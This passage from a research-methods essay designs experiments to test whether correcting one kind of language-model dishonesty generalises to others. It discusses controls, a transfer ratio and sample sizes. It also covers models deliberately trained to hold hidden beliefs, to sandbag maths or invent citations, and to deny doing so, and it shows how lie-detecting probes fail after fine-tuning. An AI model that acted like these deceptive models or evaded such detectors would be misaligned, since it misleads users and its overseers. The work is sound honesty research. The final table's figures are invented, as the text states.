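The results of Kutasov and colleagues suggest that explained corrections will generalize furthest. *No Need for Explanations* (2025) found that when a prompt showed wrong answers beside right ones, models did better without written reasons than with them in 88 per cent of comparisons. This is a reason to doubt the prediction, but it is weak evidence about training because the experiment changed the prompt, not the weights.

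### Controls

Classroom experiments usually need one control group, of students who receive no corrections. Models differ from students in ways that call for several more.

| Difference | Control or test |
|---|---|
| Students keep learning from lessons that contain no corrections. A model changes only when somebody trains it, but almost any training can affect its honesty. | The same amount of training without corrections |
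| A student can usually tell an error from a matter of taste. Training can reinforce any difference between two answers. | Purely stylistic edits |
| A teacher wants to repair a student's ignorance as well as her slips. Repairing a model's ignorance improves only its accuracy. | Corrections of sincere false beliefs |
| A student may learn from having a right answer confirmed. A model that already gives the honest answer has little left to learn from it. | Corrections where the model was already honest |
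| A student forgets as time passes. A model's weights stay the same until its next training. | A second test after unrelated training |

Casademunt and colleagues found that training on ordinary chat data made their censored models more truthful, so an untouched copy of the model is not a sufficient control. The control model should receive as many updates as the corrected one, using its own answers that annotators judged faultless. Leaving invented citations in its training data would reinforce them and make the corrections look more effective than they were. If the developer trains on preference pairs, the control can use pairs of faultless answers with the winner chosen at random.

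For the stylistic control, editors change as many words as in the real corrections without altering what the answer claims. They should also match the real corrections' effect on answer length, because Rao and colleagues found that a difference in length could produce what looked like a rapid recovery from misalignment.

*Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) used controls of this kind to study emergent misalignment. Replacing harmful examples with corrected ones before training reduced misalignment more than deleting them did. In models that were already misaligned, brief training on corrections worked better than the same amount of training on generic text. Corrections on other medical prompts worked about as well as corrections on the prompts that had caused the misalignment, which is the second step of transfer. These results suggest that the content of a correction matters, but the comparison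 with paraphrases was inconclusive after three training runs, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from rewording alone.

In the ignorance control, annotators correct the model's sincere mistakes, such as a wrong date for a real article. If these corrections reduce the other five types of failure as much as correcting lies does, the cause is probably general caution.

The fourth control uses prompts on which the model already admits it has no source. The annotator replaces one admission with another, so the model trains on the same kind of sentence as in the main experiment but has no dishonesty to unlearn. On Marks's account, this training should not reduce other types of failure at all. If it does, the model may have learned the wording of the admissions, or a habit of using it.

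A model does not change with time alone, so the nearest equivalent to a delayed test is to train both the corrected model and the control on something else, such as a few thousand programming and mathematics problems, and then repeat all six tests. The extra training might undo the corrections, which matters because a developer may well keep training a model after correcting it.

Models are in some ways easier to study than students, who learn from taking tests and never start out alike. A model's weights do not change during a test, and every condition can start from an identical copy.

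### The transfer ratio

One number can summarise how far a correction spreads. Let $c$ be the control model's failure rate and $m$ the corrected model's, with the subscript $T$ for the trained type and $U$ for the average of the untrained types. The transfer ratio is

$$R = \frac{c_U - m_U}{c_T - m_T}$$

A ratio of 0 means that only the corrected type improved, and a ratio of 1 means that the others improved just as much.

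Suppose a model fails on 38 per cent of prompts of every type, and the control stays at 38 per cent after its training. After being corrected for invented citations, the model invents citations on 10 per cent of prompts and fails on 34 per cent of prompts of other types. Compared with the control, its failure rate is 28 points lower on the trained type and 4 points lower on the untrained types, so the ratio of untrained to trained improvement is 4/28, or 0.14. If the control's rate on the untrained types had also fallen to 34 per cent, the ratio would be 0, because the 4-point drop would be an effect of training in general.

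A small drop takes a lot of evidence to detect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 38 to 34 per cent, with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, each group needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[0.38 \times 0.62 + 0.34 \times 0.66]}{0.04^2} \approx 2{,}250$$

independent prompts. By the same formula, the fall from 38 to 10 per cent needs only 33. An experiment large enough to show that the training worked could therefore be far too small to show whether it spread.

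Even 2,250 prompts per group leave the ratio uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for the 4-point drop runs from about 1.2 to 6.8 points, which puts the ratio between 0.04 and 0.24. The prompts also have to be independent. A researcher might write 75 scenarios and make 30 versions of each by changing names and numbers. If results for versions of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.1, those 2,250 prompts provide only as much information as about 580 independent ones.

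The ratio can mislead when some failures are rarer than others. If denied abilities fell from 8 to 2 per cent, the drop of 6 points would give a ratio of only 0.21. Yet three-quarters of those failures would be gone, about the same proportion as for citations. Researchers should therefore also report the proportion of failures removed. The ratio also means very little if the corrections barely reduced the type of failure they targeted, because its denominator is then tiny.

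### More types instead of more prompts

The average over the untrained types may hide large differences between them. Suppose the failure rate falls by 16 points for factual lies under pressure, 2 for flattering reversals, 1 each for overstated work and false accounts of reasoning, and 0 for denied abilities. The average is again 4 points, but the improvement may be limited to lies that resemble invented citations, since Ren and colleagues ask the model for fabricated statistics in one kind of scenario.

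With unlimited prompts, the researcher would know these five numbers exactly but would still know little about a seventh type of failure. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true drops between types, $\sigma^2/n$ the error variance from testing each type with $n$ prompts, and $K$ the number of untrained types, the standard error of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2}{nK}}$$

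Adding prompts shrinks only the second term. In the example, $\tau$ is about 6.7 points, so with five types the standard error cannot fall below 3.0. If we treat the five types as a random sample of all failure types, the 95 per cent interval for the average drop runs from −4 to 12 points. Only adding types can narrow this interval, and they have to be different in kind, because five varieties of invented reference would give similar results and little information about other failures.

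*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that examples of sycophancy fell into two clusters in two small Llama models. Probes transferred well within each cluster and poorly between them, so the table of failure types may list sycophancy as one type when a model represents it as two. Researchers can also use probes before making any corrections. If a probe trained on invented citations also detects overstated work, they can predict that correcting one will reduce the other.

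Results also vary between identical training runs. If their standard deviation is 3 points, comparing three corrected models with three controls gives a standard error of about 2.4 points, and a 4-point drop would not be convincing however many prompts were used. A dozen runs of each would reduce the standard error to 1.2 points. Liu and colleagues combined three random seeds for pretraining with three for fine-tuning and three for generating text, and their analysis did not treat sentences from the same run as independent. Repeating all 36 conditions a dozen times would require training 432 models, so a laboratory might run the full design on a small model and only the most informative conditions on a large one.

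### Checking what the model believes

The controls for ignorance and for existing honesty work only if the researcher can tell a lie from a sincere mistake. Asking a neutral question several times, as in MASK, is a first step. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute went further when they built their 13 models with hidden beliefs.

The researchers first described a hidden behaviour in a system prompt and had a model answer about 2,000 questions with that prompt in place. GPT-5.5 lightly edited the answers, and the researchers then trained the model on the questions and edited answers without the prompt. One of the resulting models invents academic citations when asked about AI safety. Another does badly on mathematics questions in English but normally in other languages. Each model discusses its behaviour in its written reasoning but denies it in its answer.

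The researchers first checked for belief by discarding any answer whose reasoning showed no clear sign of it. But the models had been trained on that reasoning and might have learned to recite it without holding the belief. So for some models, the researchers wrote new tasks that depend on the belief without mentioning it. One model secretly believes that its user is a woman. When asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender, but when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it wrote "je suis allée", with the feminine ending.

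On the new tasks, models with a belief about gender acted on it 60 per cent of the time in one version of Qwen and 78 per cent in a later one. A model can often translate a sentence acceptably without using the belief, so perfect scores were not expected. The models that underperform at mathematics reasoned about underperforming on 94 per cent of new questions. Cooney and colleagues did not report this second check for the model that invents citations, so the only evidence that it knows what it is doing is its reasoning.

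An indirect test for the nap answer could have the model help a librarian choose which of five references to order, including Hallam and Reyes. If the model leaves that article out but cites it to a user without any sign of doubt, it probably represents the article as fake. The task should not suggest that any reference is false, since that could change the belief it is meant to measure. Overstated work is easier to check because the log is in the model's context.

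Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity in these methods. Researchers who prove that a model believes something other than what it says have already detected a lie, so they can study only lies that some method can expose. A correction might remove those lies but leave better-hidden ones.

The 13 models would be useful subjects because researchers know more about what these models believe than about what most models believe. One of them invents citations. Researchers could correct its citations and then ask whether it ever invents them. If it still denied doing so, the correction would have fixed the citations but not the false denial. But this model's dishonesty came from a few thousand training examples, and might be easier to remove than dishonesty that arose during ordinary training. The censored models are a more natural test, though they cover a narrow range of subjects.

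### What probes can and cannot show

Reading a model's honesty from its internal activity would be simpler, and researchers have tried this with probes. Cooney and colleagues compared several detectors on prompted lies and on lies they had trained into their models. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.50.

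| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. It had an unfair advantage because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning.

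The first probe failed partly because its cutoff, set on ordinary text, no longer separated lies from honest answers. The probe still scored a random lie above a random honest answer 75 per cent of the time. The second probe's failure matters more for an experiment on corrections. That probe scored 0.85 when a prompt produced the hidden belief about gender but much worse when training produced it, so fine-tuning itself had probably disrupted the probe. If a probe flags fewer lies after a model is trained on corrections, the model may be more honest, or the probe may have stopped working.

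Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned two copies of a model on different random data unrelated to honesty and could distinguish them almost perfectly from their internal activity. A probe that separates a corrected model from its control may therefore detect only that the two were trained differently. Zolfaghari also trained probes to distinguish models taught right answers from models taught wrong ones. These probes were nearly perfect on the original questions, but when the questions were reworded, their AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, little better than guessing.

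In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe trained on one unusual kind of lie scored 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, so it usually ranked them backwards. A probe trained on every kind of lie at once did well on all of them. Casademunt and colleagues found that, for the smaller of their two censored models, probes trained on unrelated statements did almost as well as asking the model to judge its answers.

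So probes are worth including as a secondary measure if the researcher trains a new probe for each corrected model, uses examples of all six types, and checks the probe on reworded questions. The main result should come from comparing answers with the record.

### Predicted results

The table uses invented figures for a model trained on corrections of one type. All are percentages except the transfer ratio. It assumes that annotators notice every falsehood before training, and it counts a refusal as neither true nor false. General honesty and avoidance produce the same transfer ratio here, but they differ in how many questions the model still answers. They also differ in what happens when annotators correct ignorance instead of lies, because a model can learn to decline questions from either kind of correction. Under concealment, the ratio's denominator is close to zero. Real models may show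 a mixture of these patterns, and a ratio of 0.14 with few refusals would be closest to a narrow fix.

| Measurement | Control | Narrow fix | General honesty | Avoidance | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained type: falsehoods that annotators notice | 38 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Trained type: falsehoods according to the record | 38 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 36 |
| Untrained types: falsehoods according to the record | 38 | 37 | 16 | 16 | 38 |
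| Known questions that the model still answers | 95 | 94 | 94 | 50 | 95 |
| Untrained types after corrections of ignorance only | 38 | 38 | 33 | 17 | 38 |
| Transfer ratio, from the record | – | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.79 | Not meaningful (0/2) |
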